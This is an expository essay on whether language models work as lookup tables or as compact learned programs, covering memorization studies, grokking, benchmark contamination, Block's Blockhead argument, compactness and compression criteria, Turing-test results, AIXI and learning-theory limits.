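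But models do store some of their training text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that language models will reproduce passages from their training data if prompted with the right opening. Models reproduce more if they are larger, if the passage appears more often in the data, or if the prompt is longer. A model could therefore work as a lookup table for famous speeches and common questions and use some other method for the rest.

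Morris and colleagues tried to measure the split by repeating their experiment with real web text. They counted a passage as memorized to the extent that a model predicted it better than a reference model trained on far more data. The models memorized small training sets almost entirely. Once a training set held more information than a model could store, the model memorized less of individual passages and predicted new text better. They suggested that a model that can no longer store passages one by one has to save space by storing what the passages have in common, much as Gwern guessed for addition.

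They also found that reciting a passage doesn't prove that a model has stored it. Models trained on large datasets with duplicates removed completed passages from those datasets about as often as passages they had never seen.

### The charge that models are approximate tables

Some sceptics accept that a language model isn't an exact table, but say that it finds stored patterns similar to the question and blends them. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, describes a language model as a store of many small programs learned from data, which it retrieves and interpolates between. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by supplying enough training data. He prefers to measure how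 efficiently a system learns tasks that are new to it.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates approximate retrieval with a crude English-to-French translator. It stores "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*, and sorts words by their pairs of adjacent letters. An exact table would have no output for "kitty", which is not stored, but this translator returns *chaton* because the letter pairs in "kitty" best match those in "kitten".

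Yetman, a philosopher, wants to know whether language models work like tables or use representations, as people and animals do. He suggests that an internal state represents some feature, such as the layout of a city, if four things are true:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it lets the system deal with the feature reliably, even when conditions change a little.
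- The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A map of Toronto meets all four conditions when someone uses it to find their way. If they use it to soak up spilled milk instead, it carries just as much information but fails the other three conditions.

His reply to the approximate retrieval view is that the letter-pair translator already uses representations, since it compares each word with stored features of other words. Approximate retrieval is then one way representations could work, not an alternative to them. That is correct on his definition, but it concedes most of the sceptics' point. The same translator would turn "kite" into *chaton*, because "kite" shares letter pairs with "kitten". Chollet and Kambhampati can accept that models have some kind of representation and still doubt that it is useful far from the training examples. Experiments are needed to find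 out how far a model's method extends.

### Procedures inside trained networks

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. The moves it produced were legal 99.99 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained it again on games from which they had removed a quarter of the possible lines of play. When they tested it on games that included the missing lines, 99.98 per cent of its moves were still legal. Yetman takes this as strong evidence that the model was not using a lookup table.

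*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to read the position on the board from Othello-GPT's internal numbers. The probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares. But a powerful probe might have worked out the position itself from a record of the moves, so this result alone doesn't show that the network represents the board. When the researchers edited the internal numbers to change a piece, the model's moves changed to suit the new board, which is better evidence that it does.

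This rules out an exact table for Othello and shows that the model keeps track of the board, but the model could still be working out the board from the moves with a large collection of narrow rules.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues went further and worked out a network's entire method. The network's task was addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. After about 1,400 passes through the training sums, it had memorized them but failed on the others. Thousands of passes later, it began to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

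The finished network adds by rotating around a circle.

1. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It does this for a handful of different values of k.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of a and b to get those of the angle for a + b, using the identities that pupils learn in trigonometry.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

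With k = 1, the numbers next to the correct answer score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. Adding the scores for several values of k separates them, because only the correct answer gets the maximum score for every k.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the network's computation. The network couldn't do the held-out sums once the waves were deleted, but it did slightly better when they were all that remained. They also found that the circular method had begun to form while the network was still failing on held-out sums. The sudden improvement came later, when training with a penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers.

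This is the clearest case of training that replaces a table with a compact program, but the conditions were very favourable. The network had one task and was trained on nearly a third of all possible inputs.

Song and Ye's results suggest that a lack of room to memorize does not fully explain why networks generalize. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of all the division problems modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits, and at the capacity they measured, a model would need about 55,000 parameters to memorize them. Some models slightly smaller than this still learned to divide. Somewhat larger models had room for the answers but also learned the general method without memorizing first. Only models larger than these memorized first.

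Their explanation is that the delay depends on whether a model memorizes or generalizes faster. To measure how fast each model memorizes, they trained it on an equal amount of random data, and found that bigger models memorize much faster. Models tended to generalize at once if memorizing was slower than generalizing, and otherwise to memorize first and generalize later. The point where the two speeds were equal predicted only roughly where the delays began. On small tasks, a larger model may therefore be more likely to start as a lookup table, even if it doesn't stay one.

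When large language models add ordinary numbers, they seem to use a method between a table of sums and the carrying rule. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that the models they studied relied on many units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. Together these rules of thumb often pick out the correct answer. This method is quite close to what Chollet describes.

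### Public benchmarks and withheld tasks

A public benchmark with fixed questions is a small lookup table. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real bugs in public software. A model solves a bug if its fix passes a set of automated tests. The original fixes are public, so a model may have trained on them. If each fix takes 10,000 bits to store, all 500 would fit into about 1.4 million parameters, roughly a millionth of a trillion-parameter model.

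In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that reject correct repairs. A model that remembers the original repair can therefore pass a test that would reject a competent programmer's different but correct solution. The models may still be able to program, but their scores on this benchmark are poor evidence of it.

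Researchers can avoid this problem by disguising familiar tasks. Kambhampati's group gave language models puzzles about stacking blocks, and GPT-4 solved about a third of them. When the group replaced words like "pick up" with unrelated ones but left the logic unchanged, GPT-4 solved almost none. Its success had evidently depended on familiar wording. This was not true of every model to the same degree. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a long chain of thought before answering, solved about half of the disguised puzzles.

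Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick did something similar with colours, in an experiment that Yetman describes. They showed a model 60 examples that matched colour codes with names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34 per cent of the time. The researchers then rotated the whole colour space, so that each code had the wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model is very unlikely to have seen these pairs before, yet it scored 36 per cent, against 13 per cent when codes and names were matched at random. That rules out simple recall of the pairs, but the model still failed nearly two thirds of the time, so its grasp of colour was limited.

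The other approach is to keep the tasks secret. Each task in Chollet's ARC-AGI tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. On the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2, leading models scored about 3 per cent in May 2025, and scores passed 90 per cent in 2026.

No model could have achieved this result by storing the answers, unless the hidden tasks had leaked. The result is also evidence against the prediction that approximate retrieval would keep language models from solving puzzles they hadn't seen. It is weaker evidence that size was responsible, because the puzzle format is public and developers could generate vast numbers of similar puzzles for training. The newer systems also do far more computation on each puzzle before they answer.

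Hidden tasks also test only one kind of problem. By Shieber's bound, a score above 90 per cent on 100 puzzles picked at random is strong evidence that a model can solve most puzzles of that kind. The score doesn't show much about other kinds of problem, where the model might still depend on what it has stored.

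## Whether small size is evidence of intelligence

A student allowed one page of notes in an exam can't have written down an answer to every possible question. If she does well on a wide range of questions, she must have worked out most of the answers. Several philosophers and computer scientists similarly infer that a machine must be thinking if it converses well but is far too small to have stored its conversations. Such a machine can't be looking up whole conversations, but it is harder to justify concluding that it is thinking.

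### The compactness argument

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports the argument as a common reply to Searle's Chinese room. Critics complain that Searle gets his readers to picture a very simple program, something like a giant lookup table, and then to agree that it understands nothing. Their argument runs:

1. A lookup table could pass the Turing test without understanding anything.
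2. No such table would fit in the observable universe.
3. So any real program that passes must be far smaller than the table of its own replies.
4. Something must explain how so small a program gives so many good replies. The best explanation is that it contains representations of abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The table for an hour's test needs about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ entries, so each of the brain's 10¹⁴ or so connections would have to account for some 10¹⁷⁹² entries. Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, conclude from this mismatch that the mind can't be a lookup table, because people pass the test and no table could.

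The fourth step is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how implausible the rival explanations are. For addition, we can read the short program and see that it adds. Nobody has written a conversing program short enough to read, so the step depends partly on our failure to imagine a small one that isn't intelligent.

Aaronson finds the reply "extremely interesting" but is reluctant to endorse it. It implies that if two machines gave exactly the same answers to everything, the small one would be conscious because of its size, while the exponentially large one would not be. He doesn't argue that this is false, but he doesn't want to take a position on something so weighty.

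A more modest version of the argument avoids this consequence by treating small size as evidence that a machine is intelligent, rather than as what makes it intelligent. The student's single page of notes is a good reason to think she understands, even though her understanding doesn't consist in having only one page.

### What the table settles about computers

Aaronson uses the table mainly against people who claim that no computer could pass the Turing test. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue for a limit of this kind. The theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Lucas and Penrose held that mathematicians can recognize truths that a computer following fixed rules can never prove.

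Suppose you can always decide whether someone is conscious by exchanging at most 10²⁰ bits with them. This is generous, since conveying that much at 200 words a minute would take some 190 billion years. A table could list every possible conversation up to this length, with what a given mathematician would say next in each. The table is finite, so some program computes the mathematician's replies. Computability theory concerns only whether a program exists, however much time and memory it needs, so it can't show that computers must fail.

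Penrose replied that such a machine would get its mathematics right only by chance, and that the odds against this are enormous. Aaronson objects that Penrose had promised a task that people can do and computers can't, and that he has abandoned this promise if we have to look inside the machine to see whether it understands its correct answers.

Someone who still thinks that computers can't pass the Turing test must therefore argue about the resources a program would need. Aaronson states a claim that Penrose could have made, which he labels (*), that any program that passes the test must need time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test. The lookup table would then be more or less the best anyone could do, and no computer in the observable universe could simulate a human brain.

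The table disproves the claim that no program can pass, but it doesn't disprove (*), because the table is exponentially large. Aaronson still sees no compelling evidence that (*) is true. It would be strongly supported if people could quickly solve every case of certain puzzles for which nobody knows an efficient program, such as Sudoku on grids of any size. But people can't do this, and they are also worse than computers at factoring large numbers.

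The most promising evidence for (*) is that people sometimes notice a pattern that programs miss. A standard logic program told to put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes, with no two sharing, may try arrangements for an exponential number of steps. A person sees at once that it can't be done. But a supporter of (*) has to show that no efficient program could detect such patterns, and the failures of existing programs don't show that.

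Nobody can prove (*) at present either. A proof would have to rule out every efficient program, including those nobody has thought of. Mathematicians can't yet do this even for problems that, unlike conversation, have an exact definition of a correct answer. For example, they generally believe that some puzzles have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find (the P ≠ NP conjecture), but they haven't proved it.

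Evidence against (*) would be easier to find. If a program of ordinary size passed long and demanding tests, the table would clearly not be the most efficient approach. A determined supporter of (*) could still say that the resources needed grow exponentially but very slowly, perhaps by a tenth of a per cent with each word. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested another variant to Aaronson, in which an efficient program exists but finding it would take exponential resources.

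### Block's dilemma

Block considered adding a condition about resources to the definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, had written that the job of intelligence is to prevent an exponential explosion of search. A behaviourist could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies in a way that prevents such an explosion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed this objection at a 1978 conference and told Block he accepted the amended definition.

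Block replies that accepting the amendment means conceding his main point, because the amendment makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine. He then asks what "averts" means.

- **Avoiding the explosion:** the method never needs exponentially growing resources, however long the task. People may fail this condition. Our minds, like many AI programs, may use methods that would explode on a long enough task and succeed only because real tasks are short.
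- **Postponing the explosion:** the method may explode eventually, as long as the resources last for the tasks that actually come up. The conversation machine, or a variant of it, may then count as intelligent.

The objection to making intelligence depend on avoiding the explosion is a good one. A chess player who looks four moves ahead is using a search that grows exponentially with depth, and nobody denies that she is thinking. The objection to making intelligence depend on postponing the explosion is weaker. A complete table can't postpone it long enough, since even a table that filled the universe would run out after about 120 words from the judge. Only Block's hybrid, which combines a few stored conversations with a bag of tricks, might last an hour, and it is disputed whether such a machine could work and still be stupid.

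Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, places the condition on storage instead of search, because the table's size grows exponentially. On his "compact conception of intelligence", an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Block had called the amendment ad hoc. Shieber answers that it rules out exactly what was wrong with the table, namely that it had memorized its replies.

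A judge can check this condition without looking inside the machine, by comparing its size with the length of the messages it can handle. A trillion-parameter model can store about 36 billion short replies, enough to cover messages of about seven words. If it replies sensibly to any fifteen-word question the judge chooses, it isn't looking up all of its replies.

This avoids the dilemma because we can compare a brain's size with the length of the conversations it manages, without knowing how its requirements would grow if conversations had no length limit. People converse sensibly for far longer than ten words. A complete table always fails this comparison because its size grows with the length of the test.

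But Block also describes small machines that he thinks are "arguably" unintelligent. He imagines a computer that works out how every particle in your body would move and types whatever your fingers would type. It wouldn't have to be vastly larger to simulate a decade instead of an hour, because it would only have to solve the same equations for longer. A second computer simulates your neurons, and a third works from a description of your psychology. Asked for its favourite philosopher, the third computer calculates that you would say "Heraclitus" and produces that sound. Block suggests replacing this computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and follows a manual. The machine would give the same answer, although the person inside it wouldn't understand the question or the answer.

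These examples are less convincing than the table, because many people would say that a complete simulation of somebody's brain thinks. Block admits that he has given only part of an argument. His simulators also do little to weaken the compactness argument when we treat size as evidence. The third computer is small because it contains a working model of how a person reasons, which is roughly what we would expect from the argument.

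### Compression as a requirement

Other researchers have tried to make the condition more precise by requiring compression. In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, Dowe and Hajek (1997, revised 1998) proposed that a machine should have to pass the test and also hold its knowledge in compressed form. The second requirement concerns the machine's inner workings, not its behaviour.

Compression was chosen because it is connected with learning. Compressing a list means finding a regularity in it, such as the carrying rule in a list of sums, and that regularity may also hold for cases that aren't on the list. According to *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, work of this kind began with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction in the 1960s and led to new ways of measuring intelligence in the 1990s.

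Compression alone isn't enough for intelligence. Gauvrit and colleagues consider it necessary for a mind but point out that an image file on a hard disk is compressed too. The behaviour also has to be impressive, and a narrow test can mislead us about whether it is. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a small program that scored near the human average of 100 on IQ tests. For the picture questions it couldn't read, they gave it the average score from guessing, which is a quarter of a mark when there are four options.

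A tiny program can score about average on IQ tests without storing the answers, but hardly anyone would call it as intelligent as an average person. IQ questions come in a limited number of standard forms, and a programmer can write a separate routine for each. The argument that small size is evidence of intelligence depends on the test covering an enormous range of inputs. Otherwise, a few tricks explain the score just as well as reasoning does.

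### Intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes size part of a formula. The intelligence density of a system is

I = log₂ N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce for different inputs, and C is the length of its full description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't make the other any easier to describe. Roughly, the formula measures how many different things a system can do for each bit of its size.

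Choi applies it to a version of Blockhead that stores one reply for every possible 100-word conversation:

1. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations, so N = 10⁴⁰⁰.
2. Each reply is also 100 words long. A word chosen from 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so a reply takes about 1,330.
3. The whole table takes 10⁴⁰⁰ × 1,330 bits, so C is about 1.3 × 10⁴⁰³.
4. The logarithm of 10⁴⁰⁰ to base 2 is also about 1,330.

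The two 1,330s cancel, so the density is 1/10⁴⁰⁰, which is practically zero. In general, the density of a table like this is one divided by the number of entries.

Choi cares more about how density changes as the task grows than about its value at any one size. A system memorizes if its description grows with the number of outputs, and it knows a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of outputs grows without limit. For example, the school method of multiplication needs a 100-entry table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all, and it works for numbers of any length.

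| Digits in each number | Density of a full table | Density of the school method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.01 | about 0.008 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | about 0.08 |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | about 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | about 8 |

For single digits, the table is slightly denser, because the school method contains the same table plus rules that these problems don't require. With more digits, the school method becomes denser, and the gap grows quickly.

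The formula works well for comparing two ways of doing the same task, but as a definition of intelligence it has several counterexamples, one of which Choi concedes. A device that prints truly random characters has a short description and an unlimited supply of independent outputs, so it technically meets the criterion for knowing. The formula doesn't require the outputs to be correct, so correctness has to be added as a separate condition.

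Even if outputs must be correct, a very simple program can have a much higher density than a language model. A program that repeats whatever the user types is always correct at repeating, its description might be 1,000 bits long, and it has as many independent outputs as there are possible messages. For messages of any given length, its density is at least 16 billion times that of a language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters. Choi accepts that general-purpose systems have low density and calls this the cost of breadth. But then density can't rank systems that do different things, which most people want a measure of intelligence to do.

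Defining C is also a problem. Choi says that a circuit for adding n-bit numbers doesn't know addition, because a wider circuit needs more gates. But the circuit repeats the same five gates for each column, so one short instruction describes a circuit of any width. If C is the length of the shortest description, the circuit knows addition, but so does a complete table of sums, because one short instruction also describes how to fill it in. To exclude the table, C has to be the physical size of the system, and then a circuit that carries digits just as a child does fails the criterion.

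No real system has unlimited outputs either. Choi classifies language models as knowing because their parameters stay fixed while they produce more and more text. Yet Qiao and colleagues proved that no single transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length. In practice, Choi recommends testing a system on an input too long for it to have memorized the answer. This is sensible, but it is much closer to Shieber's comparison of size and length than to a limit at infinity.

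### Language models and the five-minute test

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest treating Blockhead as a null hypothesis about language models, a default explanation to keep until the evidence rules it out. Similarly, psychologists who study animals first try to explain clever behaviour by reflexes or simple conditioning. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because models train on a large part of the internet and can recite some of it. But Millière and Buckner argue that models are "more than mere Blockheads", because they can also blend patterns from their training data into new text.

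A model's small size shows that it isn't only a lookup table, but it could still combine a small table with a bag of tricks, as in Block's hybrid.

A short Turing test isn't good at detecting such a hybrid. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test in which each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. They told some of the language models to play a rather shy young person who used slang.

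| System | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| Weizenbaum's 1960s program | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

GPT-4.5 passed easily. When it played the character, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. An earlier two-party test by the same researchers, which Millière and Buckner cite, found that GPT-4 could pass for a person at least 30 per cent of the time. Turing predicted in 1950 that machines would reach about that level by the end of the century.

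GPT-4.5 could not have stored every likely conversation. A typical game had about eight messages. If the judge wrote four of them at ten words each, there were about 10⁶⁰ likely sets of messages from the judge alone, far more than any model can store.

The scores are still weak evidence of reasoning. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given the character, although its parameters, and so its knowledge and presumably its ability to reason, stayed the same. Much of what the judges detected was therefore manner. Weizenbaum's program, by far the most compact system in the table, did about as well as GPT-4o. It fooled nearly a quarter of judges by turning their remarks into questions, so fooling judges for five minutes can't take much understanding.

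In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney explains that a machine could beat a person at this game because the judge compares each reply with an idea of what people say, and that idea may be wrong. Suppose that people say "fine" half the time and "tired" half the time when asked how they are, but the judge expects "fine" 80 per cent of the time. A machine with "fine" as its only stored reply will look more human to this judge than people do.

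Mahoney proposed measuring a program's intelligence by how well it compresses a standard body of text. A program that predicts text well can compress it well, and one that always predicted "fine" would need extra bits whenever the next word was "tired". The measure has to include the program's own size, because otherwise a program that stored the whole text could compress it to a single bit.

A judge can also ask questions that are harder to answer with stored replies or templates. Suppose she draws four nouns at random from a list of 10,000 and asks which of the four things would last longest at the bottom of the sea, and why. There are 10¹⁶ ways to draw the nouns in order, so a model with room for 36 billion replies could have stored answers to at most about one in 280,000 of them. A template that slots the nouns into a sentence won't help, because the answer depends on what the things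 are made of. If a model answers many such questions well, it must be combining facts about the four things, which is at least a modest form of the reasoning that the compactness argument predicts.

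## Finding the right network: brute-force search and the cost of learning

A small network that converses well could exist without anyone being able to find it. Kalai suggested this possibility to Aaronson, who notes that computers could then simulate a human brain efficiently, but perhaps only with a program that people could never write. Similarly, a safe has a combination that opens it even if no one has written it down.

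With unlimited computation, finding a network is as trivial as storing a table is with unlimited space. GPT-3's parameters, for example, have an enormous but finite number of possible settings. A computer could give each setting the exam in turn and keep the first that passes. If any setting works, this search will find it, and whoever sets it up needs a reliable exam but no knowledge of language or minds.

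### Searching through every program

Aaronson describes a 1956 letter in which Kurt Gödel discussed a search of this kind with John von Neumann. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. But a program can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking every string up to that length. With an alphabet of two symbols and n = 1,000, there are more than 10³⁰¹ strings to check. Gödel asked whether a much faster method was possible, and this became the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

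In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method for problems whose answers a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a number. In one sense, it is nearly as fast as any method can be.

1. List all programs as strings of bits, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another.
2. Work in rounds. In round k, run every program of length l, up to k bits, for 2^(k−l) steps. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time.
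3. Check whatever the programs print. If no answer passes, start the next round, which allows twice as many steps.

If some program of length l finds an answer and has it checked within t steps, Levin's search takes at most about 4 × 2ˡ × t steps, ignoring the time spent switching between programs. The factor 2ˡ stays the same as the problem gets bigger, so the search slows down no faster than the best program does, even if nobody knows which program that is.

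For a 20-bit program that takes a thousand steps, the search needs about four billion steps, which takes a few seconds. But the school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits by Choi's estimate, and 2⁸⁰⁰ is about 7 × 10²⁴⁰. A computer that had performed 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have taken about 4 × 10³⁵ steps. That is too few to run every 120-bit program, the length of fifteen characters of text, for even a single step.

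### AIXI and AIXItl

Marcus Hutter extended the idea from problems with checkable answers to behaviour in general. His AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that acts in an unknown environment and tries to collect as much reward as possible. In each cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, until a final cycle m. It chooses its action by this formula:

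aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that turns the actions a₁…aₘ into exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left:

1. Treat the environment as an unknown program, and keep every program that fits what has happened so far.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so that every extra bit of length halves it.
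3. For each possible future, multiply its total reward by the combined weight of the programs that would produce it.
4. Add these up for each action now available, assuming the best choice in every later cycle, and take the action with the highest total.

Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and can pull a left or a right lever, and only two programs fit its history. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the rewards are swapped. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so the left lever scores 4/4096 and the right lever 1/4096, and AIXI pulls the left one. If more cycles remained and the left lever gave no reward, the first program would no longer fit, and AIXI would switch levers.

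In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter argues that AIXI is a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem because it could learn any task that can be learned, but he calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". No computer can run it, because some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general method can identify all of them. A computer can only produce estimates that eventually settle on the right values, and there is no general way to tell when they have.

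AIXItl is a version that a computer could run. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* and *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describe how it works:

1. Before the first cycle, go through all proofs up to a chosen length. Collect the programs that some proof shows never overstate the reward they can expect.
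2. Discard programs longer than l bits, and cut off any that exceed t steps in a cycle.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs. Each proposes an action and states how much reward it expects.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

AIXItl only considers programs with a proof that they don't overestimate their expected reward. Otherwise, a worthless program could output an enormous estimate and be chosen every time. By AIXI's standard of expected reward, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its length and time limits that has such a proof.

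There are about 2ˡ programs of up to l bits, so each cycle takes about t × 2ˡ steps. With l = 100 and t = 1 million, that is 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 40 billion years to choose one action, even though it would consider only programs of about a dozen characters or fewer. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out that a program modelling even one person's surroundings would be far too long for such a search. The survey also describes Susumu Katayama's variant, which uses a language in which every program finishes, and finds that it has the same problem with computation time.

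Block's table needs almost no computation but an impossible amount of memory, whereas AIXItl has a short description but needs an impossible amount of time. Shieber's condition that an intelligent agent must not need exponential storage is therefore not enough to rule out machines that nobody could run.

### Why examples don't fill in a table

Developers can't search through all programs, so they train networks on examples. But examples alone don't determine the answers for the cases they leave out. For instance, a table that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of three bits has eight entries. If a learner sees six of them, the other two could be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and all four possible tables fit the examples equally well. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both entries right in one of these tables, one right in two, and neither right in one, so averaged over the four it does no better than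 flipping a coin.

Likewise, for tables of any size, exactly half of those that fit the examples contain a 1 for any given unseen input. Averaged over all possible tables, every learning method is therefore right half the time on inputs it hasn't seen. This is David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem from 1996. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists it beside a matching theorem for optimization, under which all search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems.

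The theorem gives tables filled in by coin tosses the same weight as tables of sums. A learner can beat chance only by assuming that some tables are more likely than others, an assumption called an inductive bias. AIXI's inductive bias favours short programs.

An inductive bias greatly affects how many examples a learner needs. A learner that assumes nothing can only store the examples it sees. If a table has N entries and examples arrive at random, a fraction of about e^(−m/N) of the entries remains unseen after m examples. The learner guesses those and gets half right, so to be right 99 per cent of the time it can leave only 2 per cent unseen. That takes about 3.9N examples, which is about 4 million for strings of 20 bits and 5 × 10³⁰ for strings of 100 bits.

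Suppose the learner assumes that a program of at most 800 bits produces the answers, and picks any such program that fits all the examples.

1. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰¹ programs of that length.
2. A program that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs gets m random examples right with a probability below 0.99ᵐ.
3. The chance that any bad program survives is therefore below 2⁸⁰¹ × 0.99ᵐ.
4. For m = 56,000, this is less than 1 per cent.

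So 56,000 examples are enough, whether the inputs are 20 bits long or 20,000, as long as later questions come from the same source as the examples. This kind of guarantee goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning. But the learner still has to find a program that fits the examples, and brute force would mean trying up to 2⁸⁰¹ programs, far more than it has the computing power to test.

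The guarantee is also very conservative for large networks. Applied to all the settings of GPT-3's parameters, the same formula requires some 190 trillion examples, several times the number of tokens in LeCun's estimate of all public text. Trained networks often need far fewer examples than such a formula requires, as Zhang and colleagues' image classifier did when its labels were true. Training evidently favours some settings over others, a bias the formula does not include.

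### Small networks that are hard to train

Finding parameters that fit a list of examples can be hard even for a tiny network. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network of three units, each of which outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Two units read the inputs, and the third combines their outputs. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given list of examples is NP-complete. An efficient method that always decided this correctly could be used to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. If P ≠ NP, no such method exists.

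One way to avoid this difficulty is to train a bigger network than the problem requires. Blum and Rivest also gave an example in which a more powerful network was easier to train. This gives defenders of scale some support, because extra parameters may help training even when they aren't needed to store the answer.

Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that bigger networks can't always help. Their argument uses public-key ciphers, which let anyone encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key decrypt it. The owner's decryption program is short and fast. An outsider can make as many examples as she likes by encrypting her own messages and pairing each result with the original, so any efficient method that could learn to decrypt from those examples would break the cipher. Kearns and Valiant concluded that if problems such as factoring large numbers are as hard as cryptographers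 believe, no efficient method can learn to predict the output of certain small circuits, including networks with a few layers of threshold units, even slightly better than chance.

This is a concrete example of what Kalai had in mind. An efficient program exists and examples are easy to get, but finding the program from them is infeasible. It isn't evidence that conversation is as hard to learn as decryption, though, because cryptographers design ciphers to be unlearnable.

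### Parity and gradient descent

The usual way of training networks fails on a much simpler task. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Someone secretly chooses some of the n positions in a string, and a network must learn from examples to compute the parity of the bits in those positions. If the chosen positions are the first and third, the answer for the string 1011 is 0, because both of those bits are 1.

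A small network can compute any parity. It needs one threshold unit for each possible count of ones among the secret positions, up to n, with outgoing weights alternating between +1 and −1. Parity on two bits is the function that the simplest networks in Minsky and Papert's book could not compute.

Training rarely finds that network. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates a set of adjustments to the parameters, called the gradient, usually averaged over a batch of examples. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so a nearly correct guess at the secret positions scores no better than a random one. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved that the average gradient is almost the same for nearly every choice of secret positions, with differences of the order of 2^(−n/2) for strings of n bits. For 100 bits that is about 10⁻¹⁵, while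 the random variation in a batch of a million examples is about 10⁻³. The learner would need about 10³⁰ examples to detect the difference, roughly as many as there are strings to store in a table.

Yet the problem is easy to solve by elimination, the method pupils learn for simultaneous equations. Each example is an equation showing whether the sum of certain unknowns is odd or even, and a little over 100 random examples are usually enough to solve for 100 unknowns. So neither the network's size nor the amount of information in the data explains the difficulty. But if someone flips a fraction of the answers at random, elimination fails too, and nobody knows an efficient method.

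When the secret set is small, gradient descent does better. There are only 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions out of 50, compared with about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 25. Boaz Barak and colleagues reported in 2022 that ordinary networks learn such small parities in a number of steps roughly in line with the number of possible sets. The loss barely moved for most of training and then fell suddenly, much as in grokking.

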